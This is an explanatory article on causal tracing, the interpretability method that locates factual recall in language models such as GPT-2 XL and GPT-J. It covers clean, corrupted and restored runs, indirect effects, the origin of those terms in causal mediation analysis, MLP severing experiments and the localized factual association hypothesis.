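# Causal tracing and the location of factual recall in language models

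## What would it mean to locate a fact inside a language model?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a language model a factual answer depends on. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets its weights, often billions of them, so that these predictions match a large body of writing. The model learns facts about the world in the process, but nobody enters them individually, and no weight is labeled. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to look for these facts, and much of the later dispute over where models keep facts starts from its findings.

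Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, assigns the continuation "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023). When they added random noise to the model's input for the words "The Space Needle" and left the rest of the prompt alone, the probability fell to 0.001, so the answer depends on the name. The word "Seattle" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the network must supply the link between the name and the city. The question is where in the network, between input and output, this happens.

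### The fact and the prompts that elicit it

Researchers write such a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. Here the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being in a city, and the object is Seattle. The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to predict the object. In most of these studies, a model "knows" the fact if it predicts the object.

That is a weak standard. On their project page, Meng and colleagues add that knowledge of a fact should survive a change of wording, and that changing one fact should leave others alone. The triple also has a direction. Meng and colleagues found that when they edited a model's statement about a landmark's city, the reverse statement, from the city to its landmark, needed a separate edit. The results of tracing the Space Needle prompt therefore apply to recalling Seattle from the Space Needle, and may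 not hold for recalling the Space Needle from Seattle.

Most of the facts in this literature come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues compiled from an earlier collection of prompt templates called ParaRel. It has 21,919 records, covering 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects, with an average of 645 records per relation (which makes about 34 relations). One record concerns Gazi University. It holds:

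- the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", with the true object, Ankara, and a false alternative, Glasgow;
- two paraphrases of the prompt;
- ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects with the same true object, such as the Turkish Red Crescent;
- ten prompts for longer text that touch on the fact indirectly, for instance by asking how one gets to the headquarters (the ten repeat three distinct wordings).

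Each record also includes reference texts about subjects that share the false object. Most of this material is for testing edits, where an experimenter tries to make the model answer "Glasgow". Tracing needs only the prompt, the subject and the true object. Hase and colleagues caution that short English prompts with a fixed set of relations cover a basic form of factual knowledge, and that other forms may behave differently.

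### Tokens and layers

A language model processes text in tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. GPT-J's tokenizer splits "The Space Needle" into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The five remaining words of the prompt are one token each, so the prompt has nine tokens. The computation at each token in a GPT model can use only that token and earlier ones, so the last subject token, "le", is the first position at which the network has the complete name.

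The network is a transformer, a stack of layers that share a design but have separate weights. Every layer outputs a vector for each token, called the hidden state. These hidden states form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Meng and colleagues did their main traces in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, so the nine-token prompt fills a grid of 432 hidden states. Below the grid, each token has a starting vector, $h_i^{(0)}$, that encodes its identity and position. The model computes its prediction from a single hidden state, the one in the last layer at the last token, "of".

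Each layer updates the hidden state by addition:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $i$ is the token and $l$ the layer. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of attention, which the layer computes from the previous layer's hidden states at token $i$ and at all tokens before it. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, which works on token $i$ alone:

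$$u_i^{(l)} = \sigma\!\left(W_{fc}^{(l)}\,\gamma\!\left(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}\right)\right), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}^{(l)}\,u_i^{(l)}$$

The MLP takes the hidden state plus the attention output, rescales it ($\gamma$), and multiplies it by a first matrix, $W_{fc}$, which expands it into a longer vector, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ then suppresses most of the negative entries. The resulting entries are the MLP's neurons, and together they form the vector $u_i^{(l)}$. A second matrix, $W_{proj}$, turns this vector back into one of the original length. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP side by side, so its MLP does not receive the attention output of its own layer. These equations count layers from 1, but Meng and colleagues count from 0 in their layer-by-layer results, so their "layer 15" is the sixteenth layer.

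Because every update is an addition, a hidden state is a running total:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

If the hidden state at "le" is important halfway up the stack, any of the layers below may have contributed the important part.

The equations also show why only attention can move information from the subject to the end of the prompt. The addition keeps each token's total at that token, and the MLP takes input only from its own position, so attention is the only term with input from other positions. The model computes its prediction from the hidden state at "of", so attention must at some layer carry information there from the four subject tokens, either directly or through the words in between.

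The equations allow more than one answer to what information attention carries from "le" to "of". MLPs at "le" might first work out properties of the Space Needle, including its location in Seattle, and attention might then carry the result to "of". Or attention might carry little more than the building's identity, and MLPs at "of" might look up the city. Only experiments can decide between these two routes.

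The words "is in the city of" come after "le", so the hidden states at "le" are the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the Space Needle's city, architect or year of opening. At that token, the network can gather properties of the Space Needle, but it cannot yet select the one needed to complete the prompt. In some other prompts, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", part of the relation comes before the subject and can affect the states at the subject's last token.

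### Three meanings of "where the fact is"

Saying that GPT-J stores a fact in a certain place could mean that certain activations carry the fact during a run, that a certain computation produces it, or that certain weights hold it. Causal tracing directly measures only which activations carry the information. Claims about the computation and the weights need further steps, and much of the later disagreement is about those steps.

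Activations are the vectors (hidden states, attention outputs and MLP outputs) that the network computes for a particular prompt, and they exist only during that run. An older way to study them was to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the peak of that work to 2016 to 2019. A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Causal tracing addresses this limitation by intervening on the activations. It puts an activation from the normal run into a run with a damaged subject and records how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

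A recovery shows that the activation carries something the answer needs, but not that the network has already recalled the fact at that point. Suppose an experimenter damages the subject and then restores the original starting vectors of all four subject tokens, before any layer has run. "Seattle" returns in full, since the run is now identical to the normal one. Yet those vectors encode only the name's tokens and their positions, so the model has not retrieved "Seattle" by then. Finding the computation that produces the answer requires separating the contributions of single modules, for example by restoring MLP outputs and attention outputs separately.

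Even an activation from well inside the network can matter in more than one way. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that carry the content of an answer from states that direct later layers to that content. The researchers edited the hidden state at the end of questions such as which continent Kenya is in, using models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When a question named two countries, the answer depended less at later layers on the part of the state that specified which country the question asked about, but it still depended on the content. The results varied by model, and in Llama changing the request had no effect over any sustained range of layers. The distinction still applies to any causal trace, because restoring either kind of state would raise the probability of the right answer.

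There may also be no single computation to find. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that, for most of the facts it examined, more than one set of layers sufficed to retrieve the fact.

Unlike activations, weights stay fixed from one prompt to the next, and a layer applies the same two MLP matrices at every token. "At the last subject token" can therefore describe when some weights are used in a run, but not where they are. To test a claim about storage, one can change or disable weights and see what the model loses or gains. Hase and colleagues concluded from such experiments that where representations carry a fact is a separate question from where one should edit it. Where a fact is stored may also depend on how one asks for it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports finding sets of weights that are necessary,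 sufficient and specific for one fact in one task, such as completing a sentence.

### Beliefs before 2022

Suspicion had already fallen on the MLPs. They hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, while most research had gone into attention. Their proposal was to read the two matrices as a memory. Leaving out the rescaling, they wrote the MLP as

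$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

Each row of $K$ is a key, and the corresponding row of $V$ is a value. The input activates each neuron to the degree that it matches the neuron's key, and the output is the sum of all values, weighted by those activations. This is the MLP formula above with $K$ in place of $W_{fc}$ and $V$ in place of $W_{proj}$.

To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 (counting from 1), the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. In layers 10 to 16, they were more often about meaning; one key responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. When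 the researchers translated each value into a prediction of the next token, its top choice matched the actual next token of the key's best example up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers and almost never in the lower ones. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the values do seem to carry some information about the next token. But a key for television shows is much less specific than a fact about one show, and in at least 68% of cases a layer's overall prediction differed from that of every individual value in it. The results were suggestive but indirect evidence that MLPs store facts. The key-value interpretation has lasted, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the MLP in these terms.

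Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons tied to individual facts. They worked with BERT, an older kind of transformer that fills in a blank in a sentence using the words on both sides of it. They scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and adding up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded at each step. They kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, most of them in the topmost layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, and two facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

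These causal effects are real, but they show less than the name "knowledge neuron" implies. The number of neurons is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five. With those neurons set to zero, the correct answer still had about 70% of its original probability, so most of what the model needed for the fact must have been elsewhere. A recent successor, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), reports single neurons tied to single entities, mainly in early layers. Its clearest causal evidence came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the effects varied in strength between model families.

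Dai and colleagues also measured neurons only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so their top-layer result could not have revealed a contribution from the subject's tokens. Meng and colleagues studied the same question in left-to-right models and tested every token at every layer. They found an effect they had not expected at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers.

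## How does causal tracing work?

Causal tracing runs a model on the same prompt many times and compares the probability of the correct answer under three conditions. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt. In the corrupted run, it processes the prompt with the subject damaged. The corrupted-with-restoration run repeats the corrupted run but restores one activation to its value from the clean run.

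### The three runs

In the clean run, the experimenter runs the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" without changing anything, and records the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ at every token $i$ and layer $l$ and the probability $\mathbb{P}[o]$ of the correct object $o$, "Seattle".

The corrupted run uses the same tokens. The model turns them into starting vectors, and before the first layer runs, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject:

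$$h_i^{(0)} := h_i^{(0)} + \epsilon \quad \text{for every subject token } i$$

The model then computes normally. The starting vectors of "is in the city of" stay intact, but the hidden states in later layers at those positions change because attention brings in information from the damaged name. The experimenter records the new probability of "Seattle", $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$.

Because the end of the prompt is intact, the model can still predict the right kind of answer. *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, a code tutorial (Arora, 2023), reproduced the procedure in GPT-2 XL with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". The noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.976 to 0.026, but the five most probable continuations were still cities or the beginnings of city names: "Los", "San", "Seattle", "Toronto" and "Chicago".

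Causal tracing needs a corrupted run that fails, since otherwise there is nothing for restoration to recover. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) traced capital cities in several languages and found that models favor answers in some languages, which can require stronger noise. The study therefore checked that the noise pushed every probability below a set threshold.

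The restoration run starts with the same noise as the corrupted run. At one chosen token and layer, the experimenter replaces the hidden state with its value from the clean run, then lets all later layers run without further intervention. Suppose the experimenter restores the state at "le" after layer 10. In the next layer, attention can carry information from that state to later tokens. But attention at "le" also draws on "The", "Space" and "Need", which are still corrupted, so the state at "le" can move away from its clean values in higher layers.

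The architecture determines the result of restoring a few of the states, while the rest require an experiment. Restoring the last layer's state at "of" brings back the clean probability exactly, because the model computes its prediction from that state. Restoring the last layer's state at "le" has no effect, because no later attention layer can carry information from it to "of". Restoring the starting vector of "city" also has no effect, because no noise was added to it.

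### Total, indirect and fractional effects

Meng and colleagues define two quantities. The total effect is the drop in probability that the damage causes:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

The indirect effect of a hidden state is the rise in probability that its restoration causes:

$$\mathrm{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

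Here $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ is the probability of the correct object in the restoration run. Averaging over $N$ facts gives the average total effect (ATE) and, for each position in the grid, the average indirect effect (AIE):

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{TE}_n, \qquad \mathrm{AIE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{IE}_n$$

The average across prompts groups tokens by their role, such as the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt. Prompts differ in length, so the fifth token of one prompt may have a different role from the fifth token of another.

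An indirect effect of 0.09 means little without the total effect. It is almost everything if the damage cost the answer 0.10, and a small part if the damage cost it 0.90. Hase and colleagues therefore divide one by the other:

$$\text{fractional effect} = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]}{\mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]} = \frac{\mathrm{IE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

This value is 0 when the restoration changes nothing, 1 when it brings back the full original probability, and negative when it lowers the probability further. For most of their analysis, Hase and colleagues also reduce the grid to one number per layer by taking the largest effect across tokens, whereas Meng and colleagues keep the tokens separate.

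In the Space Needle example, where noise cut GPT-J's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, suppose that restoring the hidden state at "le" in some middle layer raised it to 0.600. This last number is invented for illustration. Then

$$\mathrm{TE} = 0.923 - 0.001 = 0.922, \qquad \mathrm{IE} = 0.600 - 0.001 = 0.599, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{IE}}{\mathrm{TE}} = \frac{0.599}{0.922} \approx 0.65$$

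so this one state would recover about 65% of what the damage took away.

The two versions can rank results differently when averaged over facts. Suppose a second invented fact has a clean probability of 0.101, a corrupted probability of 0.001 and a restored probability of 0.091. Its indirect effect is only 0.09, but its fractional effect is 0.90. Over the two facts, the AIE is 67% of the ATE, while the mean fractional effect is 77%. Facts that the model predicts with confidence dominate the AIE. The fractional version weights every fact equally, including those where corruption barely lowered the probability and a small change therefore becomes a large fraction.

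Neither version measures whether the model would now give the right answer. In Arora's corrupted run, the top candidate, "Los", had a probability of 0.033, so raising the probability of "Seattle" by less than 0.01 could have put it first.

A full grid needs one restoration run per hidden state. GPT-J has 28 layers and the prompt has nine tokens, so the grid takes 252 restoration runs, or 254 runs including the clean and corrupted runs.

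### Settings of the original study

To find facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, Meng and colleagues had it continue prompts from CounterFact, always taking the most probable next token. They kept a text if the model named the correct object before any other capitalized word, then drew 1,000 of these texts at random. The prompt for tracing was everything up to the object, so it could include a few words that the model had added. A text could pass this test even if the correct token had a low probability, and the average probability in the clean runs was only 27.0%.

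The noise came from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), measured over a body of text. For GPT-2 XL, Arora uses a noise standard deviation of about 0.135. Noise of this size obscures the differences between token vectors, whereas noise a third as large left too small a gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Meng and colleagues repeated each trace with ten draws of noise because the effect of a single draw can be unusually large or small. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct token to 8.47%.

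Meng and colleagues traced hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. They restored hidden states one at a time, but restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect. A hidden state is a running total, so replacing it restores the contributions of all the layers below at once. Replacing one MLP output leaves the corrupted contributions of every other layer in place. They concluded that the decisive information accumulates over several layers.

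They therefore restored the MLP outputs of ten neighboring layers (the restoration window) together, all at the same token, and did the same for attention. They plot the result for layers $l-4$ to $l+5$ at layer $l$, so the value at layer 20 is the joint effect of restoring layers 16 to 25 (counting from 0). The window is shorter near either end of the model, and at layer 0 it covers only layers 0 to 5. Arora's code uses $l-5$ to $l+4$, which shifts the window one layer earlier. Hase and colleagues use windows of five layers by default.

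An MLP trace restores MLP outputs across a window of ten layers, so a peak in it cannot identify a single layer. The window also makes MLP traces hard to compare directly with hidden-state traces, because each MLP output is only one term added to the hidden state, while a hidden-state trace restores the complete sum at one layer.

Causal tracing takes many runs. With ten draws of noise, a nine-token prompt in GPT-2 XL needs 4,320 restoration runs for the hidden states alone, and 12,960 with the MLP and attention traces included. A thousand prompts of that length would need about 13 million. But each run takes little compute in a model of this size. Arora's tutorial uses 1,008 restoration runs, covering seven tokens, 48 layers and three kinds of activation, and he expects them to finish within a minute on an ordinary graphics card.

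### Origin in causal mediation analysis

The terms "total effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's influence passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that can cause headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin.

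To measure the direct effect, one would give a patient the drug but hold the aspirin at the dose the patient would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. If $x$ stands for treatment, $x^*$ for no treatment, $Z$ for the aspirin dose and $Y$ for the outcome, the average effects are

$$\mathrm{NDE} = E\big(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}\big) - E\big(Y_{x^*}\big), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = E\big(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\big) - E\big(Y_{x^*}\big)$$

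where $Z_x$ is the dose that the patient would take if treated. The N stands for "natural", because the mediator takes the value it would naturally have had, not one that the experimenter prescribes.

Causal tracing has the form of the second formula. The intact subject corresponds to the treatment, the noised subject to no treatment, the hidden state to the aspirin (the mediator), and the probability of "Seattle" to the outcome. The restoration run uses the noised subject but sets the hidden state to the value it has when the subject is intact.

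These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) points out that neural networks don't have this problem. An experimenter can run the same prompt under any intervention and compare the results exactly.

Vig and colleagues used this to study gender bias, mainly in models of the GPT-2 family. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which is about 92.6 in this example. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron at that word's position to the value it takes when the word is "man". They swapped words, while Meng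 and colleagues added noise, but both groups copied an activation from one run into another.

Some of the effects were concentrated in a few components. In the smallest standard GPT-2 model, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer) had as much effect as changing them all. But adding up separately measured effects can greatly understate the combined effect. In GPT-2 XL, the indirect effects of individual neurons summed to 2.9, while changing all neurons together had an effect of 225.2. The negligible effects of single MLP outputs in the factual traces fit the same pattern.

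Meng and colleagues set the direct effect aside because they found it "noisy and uninformative", which they wrote was consistent with earlier results from Vig and colleagues. Computing it would involve giving the model the intact subject, holding one hidden state at its corrupted value, and comparing the outcome with the corrupted run. The result would include every route from the subject to the answer that avoids that state. Because that state is only one of 432, the direct effect describes the rest of the network more than the state itself.

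Leaving it out has a cost, though, because the indirect effect alone does not determine what happens when the state is missing. Write $\mathbb{P}_{\text{corrupt } h}[o]$ for the probability with an intact subject and one corrupted state. Then the total effect splits as

$$\mathrm{TE} = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{P}_{\text{corrupt } h}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]\big)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_{\text{corrupt } h}[o]\big)}_{\text{loss from corrupting } h \text{ alone}}$$

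In a linear system, the loss from corrupting $h$ alone equals the gain from restoring it alone, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that this does not hold in general. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does not help either, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the treatment as a whole works. Transformers are not linear, so the effects need not add up for the hidden states in a factual trace, although Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that they approximately did for attention heads.

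### What a high value means

A high indirect effect shows that restoring this activation is enough to recover part of the correct answer's lost probability when the subject is corrupted. In the invented example, restoring the state at "le" recovers about 65% of that probability. The recovery also depends on the words "is in the city of", which are intact in the corrupted run, and on the layers above the restored state, which turn it into "Seattle".

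Whether the activation is also necessary is a question about the opposite experiment, in which one starts from a clean run and takes the activation away. The two experiments can disagree. Imagine two hidden states, A and B, that both carry information about the Space Needle's city:

| How the later layers use A and B | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
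| Either one is enough | The answer returns | The answer survives |
| They need both | The answer stays lost | The answer disappears |

If restoring either of two states is enough to recover the correct answer, causal tracing gives both a high score, even though the model could do without one of them. If the later layers need both states, each gets a score of zero when restored alone. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a state does not matter.

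In addition to their traces, Hase and colleagues ran GPT-J on the normal prompt with the MLP outputs at the subject tokens set to zero in a window of five layers, and measured what proportion of the original probability disappeared. This removal test checks necessity more directly than tracing does, although later layers would also not normally receive an output of exactly zero.

Neither kind of experiment shows by itself that the fact is stored in the weights of the layer it singles out. Restoring MLP outputs excludes what other layers contributed directly to the running total, but the clean MLP outputs were themselves computed from clean inputs. If an earlier layer had already retrieved "Seattle" and the MLP merely passed it on in another form, restoring the MLP's output could raise the probability just as much. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to restore a hidden state while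 preventing the MLPs above it from responding.

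## What did the first traces, in GPT-2 XL, show?

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points (the rounded averages differ by 18.5). Restoring a single hidden state, the output of layer 15 (counting from 0) at the last subject token, recovered 8.7 of those points.

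Strong effects appeared in two regions of the grid. The early site lies at the last subject token, in the middle layers. The late site lies at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers. These are the main averages:

| Restored activations | Token | Probability of the correct answer | Average indirect effect | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (corrupted run) | – | 8.5% | – | – |
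| Hidden state, layer 15 | Last subject token | 17.2%† | 8.7 points | 47% |
| MLP outputs, layers 13–22 | Last subject token | 15.0% | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 10.1%† | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Attention outputs, layers 28–37 | Last token of the prompt | 16.5% | 8.0 points† | 43% |

The shares and the values marked with a dagger are calculated from the published numbers. The shares of the total effect overlap. A restoration at the early site can raise the probability of the answer only by changing what reaches the end of the prompt, so the early and late rows partly count the same recovery.

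The 8.7-point effect for the best hidden-state layer is in doubt. It comes from the main text of the paper and implies a restored probability of about 17.2%, but the appendix gives 15.0% for the same layer, an effect of only 6.5 points. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the best MLP window, which matches the main text. A copying error would explain the repeated number, but Meng and colleagues do not comment on it. With the lower value, one hidden state would still recover about a third of the lost probability, but no more than the MLP window does.

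The averages in the table use the same layers for every fact. When the researchers instead chose the most effective layer at the last subject token for each fact, the restored probability averaged 19.5%, or 59% of the total effect. This average is higher partly because effects peak at different layers for different facts, and partly because the largest of 48 imprecise measurements tends to be an overestimate. The same caution applies to the best MLP window for each fact, which raised the probability to 23.6% on average. Meng and colleagues describe this as nearly restoring the original prediction. The equivalent number for attention was 19.4%. *But is it really in Rome*, an online analysis of their work, also found that traces of single prompts typically concentrate on a few layers, but that the strength of the effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

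At both sites, the 95% confidence intervals separate the peak from the layers where effects are weak, so another sample of 1,000 such facts would very probably show both sites again. But the intervals don't measure how many facts follow the average pattern, and for some facts in the sample the last subject token had little effect.

### Why only the early site was news

The late site follows from the architecture. GPT-2 XL computes its prediction from the hidden state at the last token, so any information from the subject that the prediction depends on must enter that token's running total at some layer. Restoring the running total above that layer will bring back most of the answer. Only the layer had to be found by experiment. The best attention window at the last token covers layers 28 to 37, with ten more layers after it, so much of the information from the subject arrives well before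 the end of the network.

Information has to leave the subject's tokens somewhere, but the architecture did not require an early site, and training could have produced a network that worked differently. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", attention at later tokens could have taken information from "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" separately, so that the full name was assembled only at "of". Restoring any one of the four tokens would then have recovered little. Attention could also have moved the complete name to the end of the prompt in the first few layers. Restoring "le" after layer 15 would then have come too late, because no higher layer would have drawn on that token.

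For the average fact, the traces count against both possibilities. By layer 15, a single vector at the last subject token holds enough information to recover much of the lost probability. That vector can affect later tokens only through attention in layer 16 or above, so attention must still be transferring information from the subject in those layers.

The early site's position is also unexpected because the state at "le" cannot depend on the relation, which comes later in the prompt. If the network recalls facts at this token, it presumably has to recall several properties of the Space Needle together, with the relevant one selected at later tokens.

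But a strong hidden-state effect does not show that the model has recalled anything by that point. In Arora's corrupted run, the intact words were enough to make the model predict a city, so a restored state only has to make one city more likely than the others. It could do that by carrying the building's location, or just the building's identity, from which later layers work out the location.

The boundary between noised and intact tokens does not explain the early site at the last subject token. Because this is the last token to which the experimenters add noise, the effect there could have reflected the boundary and had little to do with the name. But when Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects remained concentrated at the last subject token, and MLP outputs there still had a pronounced effect. The effects did become somewhat smaller, which they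 attribute to damage to the relation.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also compared causal tracing with integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to score neurons. For five example facts with clear early sites, the integrated gradients were scattered across the grid, and neither the last subject token nor the middle MLPs stood out. This helps explain why earlier work could have missed the early site, but the disagreement does not by itself show which map is better. Gradients describe the response to small changes in an activation, whereas causal tracing replaces the whole activation.

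### MLPs and attention at the early site

Separate traces of MLP and attention outputs indicate that MLPs matter more at the early site. At the last subject token, the best MLP window recovered 6.6 points and attention recovered 1.6. Both traces used windows of ten layers, so the number of restored outputs does not explain the difference.

Attention matters at this token despite its low score. The fragment "le" does not identify the Space Needle, so attention has to bring in the rest of the name before an MLP at "le" can respond to it. However, the attention trace adds the clean attention outputs to a starting vector that still contains noise. If the MLPs need both to be clean, restoring only the attention outputs will have little effect.

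Because the MLP trace uses windows of layers, the layer given as the center of its peak depends on convention. A window that covers layers 13 to 22 has its midpoint between layers 17 and 18. Meng and colleagues plot it at layer 17 but give layer 18 as the center elsewhere in the paper.

A broad peak in an average could mean that each fact depends on MLPs in several layers, or that each depends on a single layer that differs between facts. If each fact depended on a single layer, restoring the MLP output at that layer would have a clear effect. But the researchers found that restoring single MLP outputs generally had negligible effects, which favors the explanation that each fact depends on several layers.

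The MLP trace does not show whether the MLPs add information or only pass on what their clean inputs already contained.

### Severing the MLPs

To find out, Meng and colleagues ran a further experiment, which took the following steps for each hidden state at the last subject token:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output of every MLP at the last subject token.
2. Repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, and restore the chosen hidden state to its clean value.
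3. In every layer above it, replace the MLP's output at that token with the recorded corrupted output, so that the MLPs there cannot respond to the restored state.
4. Let all other parts of the network respond normally, including attention and the MLPs at later tokens.
5. Compare the rise in the answer's probability with the rise from an ordinary restoration of the same state.

Let $h_i^{(l)}$ be the restored clean state at token $i$ and layer $l$. In an ordinary restoration, the running total at a higher layer $q$ is

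$$\tilde h_i^{(q)} = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{q}\left(\tilde a_i^{(k)} + \tilde m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

where the tildes mean that attention and the MLPs respond to the restored state. With the MLPs severed, it is

$$\bar h_i^{(q)} = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{q}\left(\bar a_i^{(k)} + m_{i,*}^{(k)}\right)$$

where $m_{i,*}^{(k)}$ is the MLP output from the corrupted run. Attention still responds, but to a running total that now includes these fixed outputs. If the indirect effect is much smaller in the second case, most of it depended on the MLPs at that token. Pearl's 2001 paper also discusses effects of this kind, which follow some of the paths from cause to outcome and block others.

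When the MLPs were severed, states in the lowest layers lost their causal effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention in the same way produced no similar gap between low and high layers.

To see what this rules out, suppose that the network derives the city at one place only. Each possibility predicts a different outcome when an experimenter restores a low-layer state at "le" and severs one kind of module at that token:

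| Where the network derives the city | MLPs at "le" severed | Attention at "le" severed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the restored layer | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| In MLPs at "le", above the restored layer | Effect disappears | Effect remains |
| In attention at "le", above the restored layer | Effect remains | Effect disappears |
| At later tokens, such as "of" | Effect remains | Effect remains |

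The results match the second possibility. If a low layer had already retrieved the city, attention could have moved it to later tokens without the MLPs at "le". If the MLPs at "of" retrieved the city from a low-layer state, severing the MLPs at "le" would not have prevented this. In higher layers, the state's effect no longer depends on the MLPs at "le", which suggests that their output has already been added to the state.

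Severing the MLP modules gives better evidence about their computation than the heatmaps do. The heatmap of MLP outputs shows that those outputs are useful once computed, while severing shows that the network depends on the modules to turn a low-layer state into something later tokens can use.

It is less certain what the modules do to that state. They may retrieve the city, or they may combine the fragments of the name into a usable representation of the building, from which MLPs at "of" then derive the city. Both accounts predict that severing the MLPs at "le" will remove the effect of low-layer states. The experiment therefore shows that MLPs at the last subject token are necessary for the effect in these restoration runs, but it does not show that they perform factual recall.

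Severing an MLP in this way withholds its normal contribution and also adds an output that the MLP computed from the corrupted name. The running total at the last subject token takes in 44 of these corrupted outputs after a restoration at layer 3, but only 17 after a restoration at layer 30. Interference from these outputs could therefore cause some of the loss in low layers.

The comparison with attention does not fully remove this concern. In an ordinary restoration at "le", attention there still draws on the corrupted tokens before it, so its outputs are already partly corrupted. Holding them at their corrupted values may change them much less than it changes the MLP outputs. For the same reason, the absence of a gap is little evidence of what attention does in a clean run, where it can collect the name from intact tokens.

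### The localized factual association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues formed the localized factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each MLP in the middle layers takes an input that encodes the subject and produces an output that contains memorized properties of that subject. These outputs add up, and attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt.

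In the Space Needle prompt, this would mean that the middle MLPs at "le" each add some information about the building, including its location. The combined information would stay at "le" until attention in the upper layers carried it to "of", where the model predicts "Seattle". On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe the early site as where the model retrieves the information, and the late site as where attention brings it to the end of the computation.

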